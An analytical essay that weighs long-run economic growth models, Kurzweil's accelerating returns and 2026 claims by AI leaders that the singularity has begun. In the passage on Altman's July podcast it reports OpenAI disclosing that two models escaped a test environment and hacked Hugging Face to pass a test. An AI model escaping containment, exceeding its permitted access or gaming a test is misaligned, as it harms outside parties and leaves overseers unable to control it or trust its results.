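He reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, not as proof that output will become infinite in 2047. New methods take time to spread, and resources can run out. In one of his simulations, a growing economy uses up its natural resources, and the explosion turns into a collapse. If the long pattern does continue, he expects another economic explosion of some kind and thinks AI is the most likely cause. But he says he doesn't know whether the recent slowdown is permanent or a pause of a century or so.

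### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Robin Hanson saw much the same history as a few long periods of ordinary exponential growth, each far faster than the last. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he took DeLong's estimates of world output, replaced the oldest ones and extended the series back to two million BC. He first modelled the series as a plain sum of exponentials, but he preferred a version in which the transition from one period to the next can be sharp or gradual.

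| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Largest from | Doubling time, preferred version | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| In between | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both versions had average errors of under 2%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004.

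Growth rates can jump in this model because a fast-growing activity may start too small to notice. For example, an old economy of 1,000 units might double every 900 years while a new sector of one unit doubles every 15. At first total output grows at 0.08% a year. After a century the new sector is still less than a tenth of the whole, and growth is about 0.5%. Fifty years later the two are nearly equal and growth is 2.2%, and after another fifty it is above 4%. Then it levels off at 4.6%. An economist who lived through the middle of this would see growth accelerate, just as it does on a hyperbola, and could tell the two models apart only when the acceleration stopped.

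In Hanson's preferred version, each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If another transition of similar size came, the world economy would double every one to two weeks, or slightly longer. He thought this could happen within a century. The estimate rests on just three earlier jumps. One of them is from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human hunting societies, and brain size hardly measures output. The plain-sum version gives a doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years.

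Hanson and Roodman therefore disagree less about where growth is heading than about how it gets there. Roodman has growth speeding up gradually as the economy gets larger. Hanson has the growth rate holding steady for centuries or millennia and then jumping, so in his view a long stretch of steady growth doesn't show that the acceleration has ended. Roodman points out that if new growth modes kept arriving at ever shorter intervals, they would also add up to a singularity.

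### What the ancient data can support

The most thorough criticism of the hyperbola is Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), which concludes that there is very little evidence for a hyperbolic trend before the Industrial Revolution. Growth certainly rose around that time, but a one-off transition explains the rise at least as well as a hyperbola does.

He objects mainly to the data. As far as he can tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The later ancient figures are not much more independent. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reports that the economic historian Angus Maddison's pre-1500 figures draw heavily on a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy and Jones wrote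 that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often," in a passage about their early estimates that Roodman quotes.

Output figures don't add much independent evidence either. DeLong built his ancient output series from Kremer's population figures and an assumed relation between population growth and income. Roodman's starting value is population multiplied by a subsistence wage. These series already assume much of the Malthusian half of Kremer's theory, so a good fit between the theory and the ancient output figures partly reflects that assumption.

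An error in a single population estimate could make slowing growth look like acceleration. In Kremer's figures, the population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and about every 1,130 years between AD 1 and 1500. But if the true population in AD 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,040 years, which means growth slowed.

Replying to Garfinkel's post, Christiano accepted that errors of this size are plausible and that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are mostly unreliable. He thought this removed one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration but supplied none against it. The figures since 1500, which Garfinkel does trust, show growth speeding up repeatedly, and a model of three exponentials fits them badly. Such a model also has more adjustable parameters than Roodman's, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong.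 Garfinkel had also used archaeological data, including population estimates from radiocarbon dating. Christiano doubted that these can track changes in growth among people whose way of life and physical remains were also changing.

He conceded that there is one good reason in principle to expect a jump at the start of farming. Wild food doesn't increase much but farmed food can, so the total would start to grow faster once farming supplied more food than foraging. He thought there were too many stories about sudden breaks within the last ten thousand years for any one of them to be convincing.

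Yakovenko's refit partly matches each side's view. It shows population growth speeding up abruptly around 1700, as Garfinkel would expect, and then following a hyperbola for three centuries, as Christiano would expect. But the part before 1700 relies on the same sort of estimates of ancient populations.

Modern data are much better, and they count against simple versions of both models. In Hanson's preferred version, the farming and industrial modes contribute equally in 2020, so growth should be halfway between their rates, at about 5.5% a year. That is closer than Roodman's 6.7% to the actual 3.7%, but still well above it.

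Long steady growth in the richest countries is also hard to reconcile with the hyperbola. Income per person in the United States has grown at a nearly constant rate since 1820, averaging 1.7% a year. The economist Charles Jones proposes that research gets harder as it advances, so steady progress requires a steadily growing population. In his account, the old acceleration was real but ended once extra output stopped producing extra people. Roodman objects that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person barely changed. A possible answer, from Alexander's essay, is that a rising share of the population went into research. This can sustain progress for a long time, but not forever, because the share can't exceed 100%.

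Holden Karnofsky, who has relied on the accelerating pattern in his own writing about AI, calls it a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. That seems fair for the record as a whole. Growth clearly accelerated from about 1500 until the middle of the twentieth century, but the acceleration has since stopped, and the figures from before 1500 are too poor to tell a smooth curve from a few jumps. Kremer's mechanism explains both the acceleration and its end, which is a better reason to believe in it than any fit to population estimates for 5000 BC.

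### Whether AI could restore the loop

The loop needs researchers whose numbers rise with output. People filled that role until they began having smaller families. Alexander suggests that AI could fill it next, since it might offer a way "to convert money into researchers". A richer world would run more AI systems, which would make more discoveries and so make the world richer still.

The algebra is the same as before. Suppose the world spends a fixed share of its output on AI researchers, each of which costs the same to run, and suppose that output is proportional to technology. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to A, and technology grows at a rate proportional to its own level:

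(1/A) dA/dt = hA

where h is a constant. Growth is hyperbolic again, even if the human population is constant or falling. The AI systems do not have to be cleverer than people. They have to be able to do the research, and more money has to buy more of it.

The second requirement is the hard one to meet. A reader who worked on energy storage commented on Alexander's essay that AI would make human researchers more productive long before it did research itself. Alexander agreed, but thought such help would not be enough to restart hyperbolic growth. If one AI system doubles what a researcher can do, a second one won't triple it. As long as the work needs people, their number limits the feedback loop. Even if people were no longer needed, he expected some other bottleneck eventually, though he thought things "could get very strange" first.

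If AI does close the loop, the old curves are a poor guide to when growth would speed up or how fast it would be. Roodman's date of 2047 is based on a history in which each new researcher took about twenty years to raise and educate. A computer can copy an AI system in minutes, but the chips and power to run it may be scarce, and research problems may have become much harder since 1700. Roodman's projection also assumes that the loop never broke, so it can't predict when engineers will repair it.

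Christiano imagines that it might begin with something like Hanson's hidden sector, an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. By the time this sector makes up a tenth of world output, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds ten. If it started at a thousandth of world output, it would need between six and seven doublings to reach a tenth, so it could grow at this pace for roughly seven to thirteen years before it had that much effect on world growth.

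## The view that computing continues one long acceleration

In the late twentieth century, world population and output fell below the hyperbolic curves they had been following, but the amount of computing a dollar could buy kept rising rapidly. The inventor Ray Kurzweil regards this rise as the latest stage of an acceleration that began with life, and he calls the underlying pattern the law of accelerating returns. If he is right, falling birth rates did not end the acceleration, because by then it no longer depended on the number of people.

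### Kurzweil's feedback loop

Kurzweil proposed the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and developed it in a 2001 essay. In his account, each stage of evolution, biological or technical, produces better methods that the next stage uses to progress faster. Language, writing and the scientific method each made later discoveries easier. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and wired them by hand, then used those computers to design better ones.

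His model has two main quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW

This is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds spending on computing, N, which he assumes also grows exponentially. The equation becomes dW/dt = abNW, and the growth rate rises exponentially. Doubling times shrink, but unlike Kremer's population curve, this one does not reach infinity in finite time. The result also depends on continued growth in spending, which nothing in the model explains.

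The essay's best-known claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure follows if the rate of progress doubles every decade and each decade counts at the pace it reaches by its end:

20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240 ≈ 20,000 years

The arithmetic is sound, but progress in general, unlike computing power, has no unit, so nobody can check whether its rate doubled in a given decade.

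### Computing technologies and the dates 2029 and 2045

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the period since engineers began making chips. Kurzweil extended the record backwards by measuring calculations per second per dollar. His chart starts with the punch-card machines of the 1890 American census and continues through electrical relays, vacuum tubes, individual transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology followed its own logistic curve. As one approached its limit, engineers had more reason to develop the next, and the combined curve kept climbing. Kurzweil expects three-dimensional circuits to take over when flat chips run out of room.

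The chart is the strongest part of his case, because the quantity is measurable and has grown through several changes of technology, but it is weaker evidence that the growth rate keeps rising. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that computing per dollar had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year since. In a 2024 TED talk he put the total increase since 1939 at about 75 quadrillion-fold, which is 56 doublings in 85 years. If computing per dollar had kept doubling every year after 1966, the total would have been about 70 doublings. Together, his figures imply that a doubling after 1966 took about 16 months on average, so the acceleration he described in 2001 did not last. The estimate is rough because the end points are single machines, but the growth looks more like a plain exponential than a double one.

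Kurzweil's two famous dates come from extending this curve. He predicts that by 2029 a machine will pass a demanding Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He sets the singularity in 2045, and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) shows the calculation behind that date. He assumes that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform about 10²⁶. He estimates that $1,000 will buy that much computing in the mid-2040s. The trillion dollars he guesses will be spent on computing each year would buy a billion times as much.

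This view dates the singularity to 2045 because it expects people to build machines that year with a billion times the raw capacity of all human brains. The growth curve does not change in 2045, so the date depends on the threshold chosen. If computing per dollar doubles annually, a threshold of a million times would put the singularity about ten years earlier. The calculation also equates raw computing capacity with intelligence, although a fast computer with poor software is not intelligent.

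Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He now describes 2045 mainly as the time by which people will have multiplied their intelligence a millionfold by connecting their brains to computers. That year he told the *Guardian* that 2029 was a conservative estimate, though AI might need a few more years to beat the best people at some skills, such as writing an Oscar-winning screenplay.

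### The milestone chart

Kurzweil drew a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" to show that computing continues a much older trend. Each dot marks a major event, such as the origin of life, the first mammals, farming, printing or the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The dots lie close to a straight line that runs down towards the present.

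Part of this pattern comes from the way the chart works. The next event on the list must also lie in the past, so an event from 100 years ago cannot be followed by a gap of more than 100 years. Recent events would therefore have short gaps even if change were not accelerating.

The choice of events matters more. People know the recent past in finer detail and tend to divide it into more pieces. Suppose one notable event had occurred every year for a billion years. A writer who picked three events from the past decade, three from the rest of the past century, three from the rest of the millennium and so on would get gaps of a few years, then a few decades, then a few centuries. On Kurzweil's axes these would form a nearly straight line, and the apparent acceleration would come entirely from the writer's choice of events.

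Kurzweil answered this objection by plotting fifteen lists that other people had made, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists differ in their events but produce much the same line. This answers the suspicion that Kurzweil chose events to suit his theory, but the lists could still share a bias, because all fifteen compilers looked back from the twentieth century or just after it.

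The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had gathered many of these lists for a 2002 article on the growth of complexity, but he drew a different conclusion from them. He assumed that the milestones were equally important, and defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next one. A shorter gap therefore means a larger jump in complexity. He found that a logistic curve fit these jumps at least as well as an exponential. On the logistic curve, the rate of change peaks around the present and then declines. Modis accused Kurzweil of mistaking the lower half of a logistic curve for an exponential.

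In 2021 Modis added that if the exponential were right, about five milestones as important as the transistor, nuclear energy or the internet should have appeared in the previous twenty years, but he could find none. Kurzweil generally answers arguments from logistic curves as he does for computing, by saying that each technology levels off and another replaces it.

Modis's test also has a weakness, because people often need decades to see which events were important. A list made today would probably include large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and some of the work on them falls within the twenty years he considers empty. The milestone lists cannot be used to settle whether Modis or Kurzweil is right, because both must assume that the lists give events equal weight across billions of years, and nobody can check this.

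### Kelly's argument that the singularity is always near

The writer Kevin Kelly made a more general objection in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, since reposted on his blog, The Technium. He calls the singularity "a traveling mirage that moves along with us". An exponential curve drawn on ordinary axes looks almost flat until just before the present, when it seems to shoot upwards, but only because the chart ends there. If someone extends the chart by ten years, the part that looked vertical now looks flat, and a new vertical part appears at the end.

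The next table tests this on the exponential that doubles every 20 years and the hyperbola that becomes infinite in year 40, both from the start of the report. It gives each curve's value ten years earlier as a share of its current value.

| Observer's year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 75% |
| 20 | 71% | 67% |
| 30 | 71% | 50% |
| 39 | 71% | 9% |

On an exponential curve, the past always looks the same in proportion to the present, so an observer can't work out the date from the curve's shape. On a hyperbola, the past looks different from each date because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. An observer in year 30 who knows that the last two doublings took twenty and then ten years can work out that the curve reaches infinity in year 40. The projected date is the same for every observer, which is why von Foerster's Charlemagne could have made a rough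 forecast.

Kelly also applies his argument to the milestone chart. He shows a version that the journalist Kevin Drum extended to the present, which again points to a singularity now, and says that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have pointed to one then. But a straight line on that chart isn't exponential growth. If each gap between milestones is a fixed fraction of the time left before some date, the milestones crowd together towards that date, as on a hyperbola.

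Suppose milestones really had come 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years before the year 2000. Someone in 1800 would have known of the first four, separated by gaps of 800, 400 and 200 years, and could have calculated that the sequence would converge on 2000. Franklin would have placed the singularity in 1800 only if he had filled his list with events from his own century. Kelly's example is therefore good evidence that people choose milestones by how recent they are, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics of exponentials.

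The argument also does not quite rule out Kurzweil's dates. He compares computing power with a fixed standard, the human brain. A curve with no special point can still pass that standard at a definite time, but he needs to show that passing it matters.

Kelly doubts that there would be an intelligence explosion. He notes that a chimpanzee is far cleverer than an ant but can't make a mind cleverer than its own. People may be able to build a mind only as good as theirs, or a better one that can't build a mind better than itself. Good assumes in his argument that neither is the case.

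He also thinks that people living through such a change cannot see it. He imagines a group around a campfire 100,000 years ago. One of them announces that they are all talking, and the others have no idea what he means. That seems plausible for language, which grew over many generations. But it fits the Industrial Revolution badly. English textile workers were smashing the new machines in the 1810s, so a great change was obvious to them, even if nobody at the time knew where it would lead.

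### Karpathy's intelligence explosion at 2% a year

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's AI team, used the idea of one long acceleration to forecast a calm future. In the October 2025 podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a million AI copies of a researcher like him would set off an intelligence explosion. Karpathy said yes, but added that "we're in an intelligence explosion already and have been for decades".

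He sees AI as an extension of computing. A compiler translates readable code into machine instructions, so programmers don't have to write those themselves. Code editors, search engines and autocomplete saved them further work. Each tool helped engineers build the next, so in his view recursive self-improvement has gone on since the early days of software. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, take over a little more of the work.

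Karpathy had also looked for earlier inventions in the statistics. He expected computers and mobile phones to show up as faster growth in output, but couldn't see either. The first iPhone, for example, had no App Store. Its features arrived over years and people adopted them gradually, so its effect was too spread out to produce a visible rise in growth. He expects the same of AI, with output still growing at about 2% a year.

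Computers are somewhat visible in the productivity data. American output per hour grew roughly twice as fast from 1995 to 2004 as in the two decades before, and many economists credit information technology with much of the difference. Productivity growth then slowed, which is closer to what Karpathy would expect. But growth could hold steady at 2% either because individual inventions matter little or because it needs a constant supply of large ones to offset the rising difficulty of research. Karpathy leans towards the second explanation when he agrees that the internet helped to keep growth at 2%, but he doesn't explain why AI should add just enough to keep it there.

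His use of "explosion" is also unusual. In Good's explosion, the growth of machine intelligence itself speeds up, but at 2% a year, output doubles every 35 years and will still be doubling at that pace a century from now. Karpathy says the curve will become "extremely vertical", but Kelly showed that any exponential looks that way from its latest point.

Karpathy expects a world full of autonomous systems to be very foreign, even if output grows slowly. He thinks the most likely outcome is that people gradually lose understanding and control of what is happening. He imagines many systems competing, with some going rogue and others fighting them off. This is close to Vinge's singularity, but without a sudden change in economic growth.

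### Better tools or more workers

Patel objected that Karpathy's constant rate depends on where the record starts. Growth has been fairly steady over the last two or three centuries, but over ten thousand years it rose from almost nothing to 2%. Karpathy replied that he was suspicious of records from before the Industrial Revolution. That suspicion is reasonable for the ancient data but much less so for the centuries just before 1800. Patel did not attribute the rise to a single invention. He said that anyone who looked closely at 1770 or 1870 would have found no magic moment, yet growth had still become about ten times as fast.

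He argued mainly that AI could be labour itself, whereas earlier inventions were tools for labourers. He said companies are always short of talented people. An AI that could fully replace a person at a computer would amount to billions of extra workers, who could start companies, make inventions and find their own place in the economy, as a skilled immigrant does. He cited Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which had many capable people and relatively little capital, as precedents for growth above 10% a year. Over ten years, growth of 2% a year raises output by 22%, while growth of 20% a year multiplies it by about six.

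Hong Kong and Shenzhen are a weaker precedent than they seem, because they could copy technology and methods that richer places had already developed, while the world as a whole has nobody to copy. Billions of AI researchers might make up for this by inventing quickly, but whether they could is the point in dispute.

Karpathy answered that computing had been labour too, since people once did calculations for a living, and that machines took over those jobs without changing the growth rate. He also thought Patel was assuming a fully general human mind "in a box", whereas he expected real systems to do some things well, fail at others and spread gradually. The two men disagree more about whether a complete substitute for a worker will ever arrive as a distinct thing than about what it would do. A compiler makes a programmer more productive but still needs one. Karpathy's comparison holds for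 such tools, which leave Alexander's limit on the feedback loop in place, but it would fail if the tools stopped needing people.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Karpathy accepts an intelligence explosion but refuses to include any feedback from it in his forecast. Mowshowitz argued that the long trend Karpathy relies on is itself speeding up. Multicellular life took billions of years to appear, and near-human intelligence took hundreds of millions more. Getting from farming to industry then took thousands of years, getting from industry to the information age took hundreds, and getting from the first useful general AI to systems that beat people in many fields took a few years.

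This argument resembles Kurzweil's milestone chart and has the same weakness, since Mowshowitz chose the steps while looking back from 2025. His evidence from recent years is better. Investment in AI had grown enormously and AI was already helping to speed up AI research, so he thought it strange to expect the ten years after 2025 to resemble the ten before. He also gave a counterexample to the idea that growth will always stay on trend despite new technology. If a superhuman AI did nothing except design a cheap, safe fusion power plant that people could build in a reasonable time, that alone would disturb the 2% growth trend.

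Karpathy used self-driving cars as his example of computers doing labour while business went on as usual. Mowshowitz noted that the robotaxi company Waymo gave 100,000 rides a week in August 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025, and was forecast to reach about 500,000 by the end of that year. That would still be only about 0.5% of American taxi and ride-hailing trips, far too few to affect national output. Like the small new sector in Hanson's model, such an industry could be about to take over before it shows in the statistics. Waymo's rides more than doubled in the eight months to April 2025. If they kept doubling every six to eight months, they would grow from 0.5% to half of all trips in about four years.

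### How Karpathy's view has moved

In the October interview, Karpathy gave a practical reason to doubt that an AI-driven explosion was close. He had just written nanochat, a small chatbot program of about 8,000 lines, and had found AI agents of little use for it. They kept trying to replace his unusual code with the standard version. He concluded that agents were poor at writing code that nobody had written before, which is what AI research requires.

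Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within three months. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80% of it to agents in December. He called this the biggest change to how he works in about two decades of programming, and said the agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". They still made the mistakes of a hasty junior developer, and he advised people to watch them closely.

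*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes a March 2026 experiment in which Karpathy let an AI agent do research, a process he called autoresearch. The agent changed the training code of a small language model, ran a short test, kept the change if it helped, and tried again. In two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, they cut its training time by 11%. Karpathy predicted that every leading AI company would work this way, with people contributing "on the edges" if they wished.

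The agent was improving a much smaller model, not itself, and the training code was only 630 lines. Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered automated machine learning, in which programs have for years searched for better model designs. He replied that the older programs could not write arbitrary code or learn from their earlier experiments. The results surprised Karpathy himself, who said in an interview that month, transcribed in Versolexis' *Andrej Karpathy on code agents, autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*, that he had already tuned the code by hand, with two decades of experience, and that overnight the agent found settings he had missed.

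In the same interview, he said the method works only where a computer can score the result. Elsewhere the models improve slowly, and he complained that they still gave the same joke about atoms as they had several years before. He also expected digital work to change far faster than physical work, because copying information is much easier than moving matter. He said there was now an "overhang" of digital work that AI had yet to transform. In October, Karpathy had described Patel's prediction of a jump in growth as a bet on such an overhang, and had not been persuaded.

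In May 2026 he joined the AI company Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he would help launch a team that uses its model, Claude, to speed up research on pretraining, the stage at which a model gets most of its knowledge. This weakens the comparison with compilers, because no compiler ever chose which experiment to run next. It doesn't contradict his forecast of 2% growth, which depends on how quickly the rest of the economy changes.

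Patel's forecast has moved much further. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

Even so, fast progress in AI need not produce the growth Patel imagined. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening but think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in advanced economies in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. At that rate, an economy doubles in about 16 years, less than half the time it takes at Karpathy's 2%.

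## The view that AI began the singularity in the mid-2020s

Karpathy thinks an intelligence explosion has been going on for decades, but other leaders of AI companies say that AI started something new in the mid-2020s. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return. Someone who fell through the horizon of a very large black hole would feel nothing special at that moment. The image therefore suits both parts of Altman's claim, that there is no way back and that life still seems normal.

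### Why Altman thinks takeoff has started

Altman wrote that AI systems were already smarter than people in many ways and made their users much more productive. He thought the least likely part of the work was over, because the scientific insights behind models such as GPT-4 and o3 would lead to much more progress. He expected that progress to be self-reinforcing.

He put the most stress on the feedback loop in research. Scientists reported that AI made them two or three times as productive, and AI researchers could use the same tools to build better AI. If they could do a decade of research in a year or a month, he argued, progress would obviously be much faster. He admitted that this was not an AI rewriting its own code without help, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

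In another loop, companies spend the revenue from AI on data centres that run more powerful AI. Altman thought robots might soon add one more loop. Once people had built the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, those robots could mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories, and so build more robots, chip plants and data centres.

In June 2025 the robot loop had not started, and the money loop was not new, since companies have long reinvested their earnings without causing an explosion. The claim that a takeoff *has started* therefore depends mostly on the research loop, which can level off. If the first round of AI tools makes AI research 100% faster, the next round adds 50%, the next 25%, and so on, research keeps speeding up but never gets past about 4.8 times its original speed. Altman gives no reason to think the gains will stay as large from one round to the next.

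He says the change feels undramatic because people get used to each advance. They are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel. "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes," he writes. He also describes progress as a smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. As an example, he says the AI of 2025 would have sounded crazy in 2020, yet people lived through those five years without much fuss.

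This uses Kelly's argument for the opposite purpose, but the curve's shape still can't show that takeoff began in 2025 rather than in 2015 or 1955. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes this objection in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, calling it "a very bad idea" to treat the impression of a critical point as evidence of one. Altman therefore has to rely on the research loop to distinguish 2025 from any other year.

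### His forecasts for 2026 and 2027

Altman also wrote that 2025 had brought agents able to do "real cognitive work", that 2026 would likely bring "systems that can figure out novel insights", and that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world.

The results of 2026 went well beyond the forecast. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was posed in 1859. The education writer Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, lists other results from the same autumn. But someone who expected AI to keep improving at its old pace could have made the same forecast, so its success is better evidence that Altman has good judgement than that a takeoff has begun.

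The robot forecast isn't due yet. Robots have welded cars since the 1960s, so he presumably meant robots that can do many different jobs. ForkLog, citing the research firm Counterpoint, puts worldwide shipments of humanoid robots in 2025 at 16,000, mainly for data collection and research. If shipments doubled every year, the running total would reach a million at the end of 2030. Robots may well do useful work in 2027, but the loop in which they build one another looks further off.

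### Clark's lecture to the IMF

On 17 October 2026, Jack Clark, a former journalist who co-founded Anthropic, gave a lecture in Bangkok to the economists and officials at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). "The singularity is here," he told them, according to the text in his newsletter, *Import AI 477* (2026).

Clark quoted Vinge's line about a point where existing models must be discarded, but he used a milder definition, in which AI speeds up science and technology as a whole until people find it hard to keep up. The difference matters because he went on to tell the audience what to expect in the coming years, which would be impossible if prediction had already stopped working.

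Clark began his case with software, saying that AI was now better at programming than the vast majority of engineers and that Anthropic's researchers produced almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. The amount of code is an awkward measure of progress, since people write more when it takes less effort, including code that nobody would have bothered with before. In science, he said, AI had contributed core insights to long-standing problems in mathematics, researchers had used it to design viruses from scratch, drugs designed largely by AI were in trials, and AI systems were increasingly able to run laboratory equipment remotely. He thought the most important point was that most of these uses rely on a single general model, so an improvement to the model can help every field at once.

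Extending this argument to all of science depends on the number of researchers. Clark said that research productivity has fallen for half a century while the number of researchers has grown, because new ideas are getting harder to find. AI could supply far more researchers. According to 凤凰网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a Chinese report on the lecture, he contrasted today's roughly ten million researchers with a possible billion virtual ones, and imagined one human scientist leading hundreds or thousands of AI scientists. This is Alexander's idea of turning money into researchers, on a very large scale.

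How much it would speed up science depends on how much of science is thinking. If thinking takes up a share s of a project's time, and AI makes that part f times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/f)

times as fast. When s is one half, even instant thinking only doubles the speed. Mathematics is almost all thinking, and a computer can check a finished proof. Medicine is different. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, puts the usual time for a drug candidate to get through the regulatory process at seven to eight years. If researchers now spend four years finding a candidate, an AI that found one instantly would cut the total from about twelve years to eight.

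A billion AI scientists could still work on many drugs at once, so the number of new drugs per year might rise a lot even if each took eight years, but laboratories and patients would then be in short supply. Amodei expects AI to overload the approval system unless regulators reform it, for instance by accepting simulations in place of some experiments. So although Clark's examples from mathematics are his best evidence of what AI can do, they are his weakest guide to how fast science as a whole will move.

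Georgieva (2026), the head of the IMF, expected much less from AI. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, published two days before the lecture, she wrote that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade, which would leave output about 5% higher at the end. She added that technological transformations "rarely happen overnight". She and Clark could both be right if discoveries speed up soon but take more than ten years to reach the economy.

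### What Musk, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei said in 2026

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI, said on a podcast in January that "we have entered the technological singularity". LaPresse (2026) reports that he called it a point of no return, like an event horizon. His evidence was mainly the pace of change. In Stellar Moments' summary of the podcast, *Elon Musk on AGI, the Singularity, and Why China May Win* (2026), he compares AI with the chess program Stockfish, whose games against itself contain moves no human can understand, and expects AI to reach that level in every field. Later that month he said at Davos that AI would be smarter than any individual person by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, as PPC Land reports. In February he called a social network for AI agents the beginning of the singularity, according to Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network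 where AI agents talk*, although he had said in January that we had already entered it.

Demis Hassabis, then running Google DeepMind, ended Google's developer conference in May by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he meant the era we are in. That year felt to him like the beginning because AI agents and AI coding had started to work properly and AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics.

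In July, Altman went further than he had in his essay, saying on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity," as ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports. The episode came out days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to get material that would help them pass the test. By December, however, Altman was saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders's *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026).

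Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* notes that Amodei prefers the term "the AI exponential". He means that AI's abilities have risen predictably with computing power for more than a decade, with no single moment of arrival. Yet his factual claims are among the strongest. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI had become better at building AI. If he is right, the doubling time has shrunk, and AI is now advancing faster than the exponential trend his term describes.

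### How the answer depends on the criterion

These people are not all claiming that the same thing has begun. The table separates the main criteria.

| "It has begun" means that … | Answer in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI does a substantial part of the work on better AI | Yes |
| AI designs its own successors with little human guidance | No |
| AI matches or beats the best people at some important intellectual work | Yes |
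| AI beats the best people at all intellectual work | No |
| Science as a whole is moving too fast for people to keep up | Not yet clear, though mathematics comes close |
| Nobody could now stop or reverse the process | Nobody knows |

Altman's "larval" self-improvement and Amodei's account of the summer meet the loosest criterion for self-improvement, but neither man thinks AI has met the strict one. Altman said in December that he was not very confident people could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without something going wrong. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, which would make little sense if it had already happened. Wisdom of Crowds reports that Clark, pressed for a date in June, named 2028. His October announcement was about the pace of science, not AI that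 designs its successors.

When Altman went from saying "in the singularity" to "on the eve" of it, he may have switched from the loose criterion to the strict one rather than retreated. In December he also wanted governments to limit how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". Vinge defined the singularity as the point where such predictions fail, so Altman was in effect asking governments to prevent or at least delay it.

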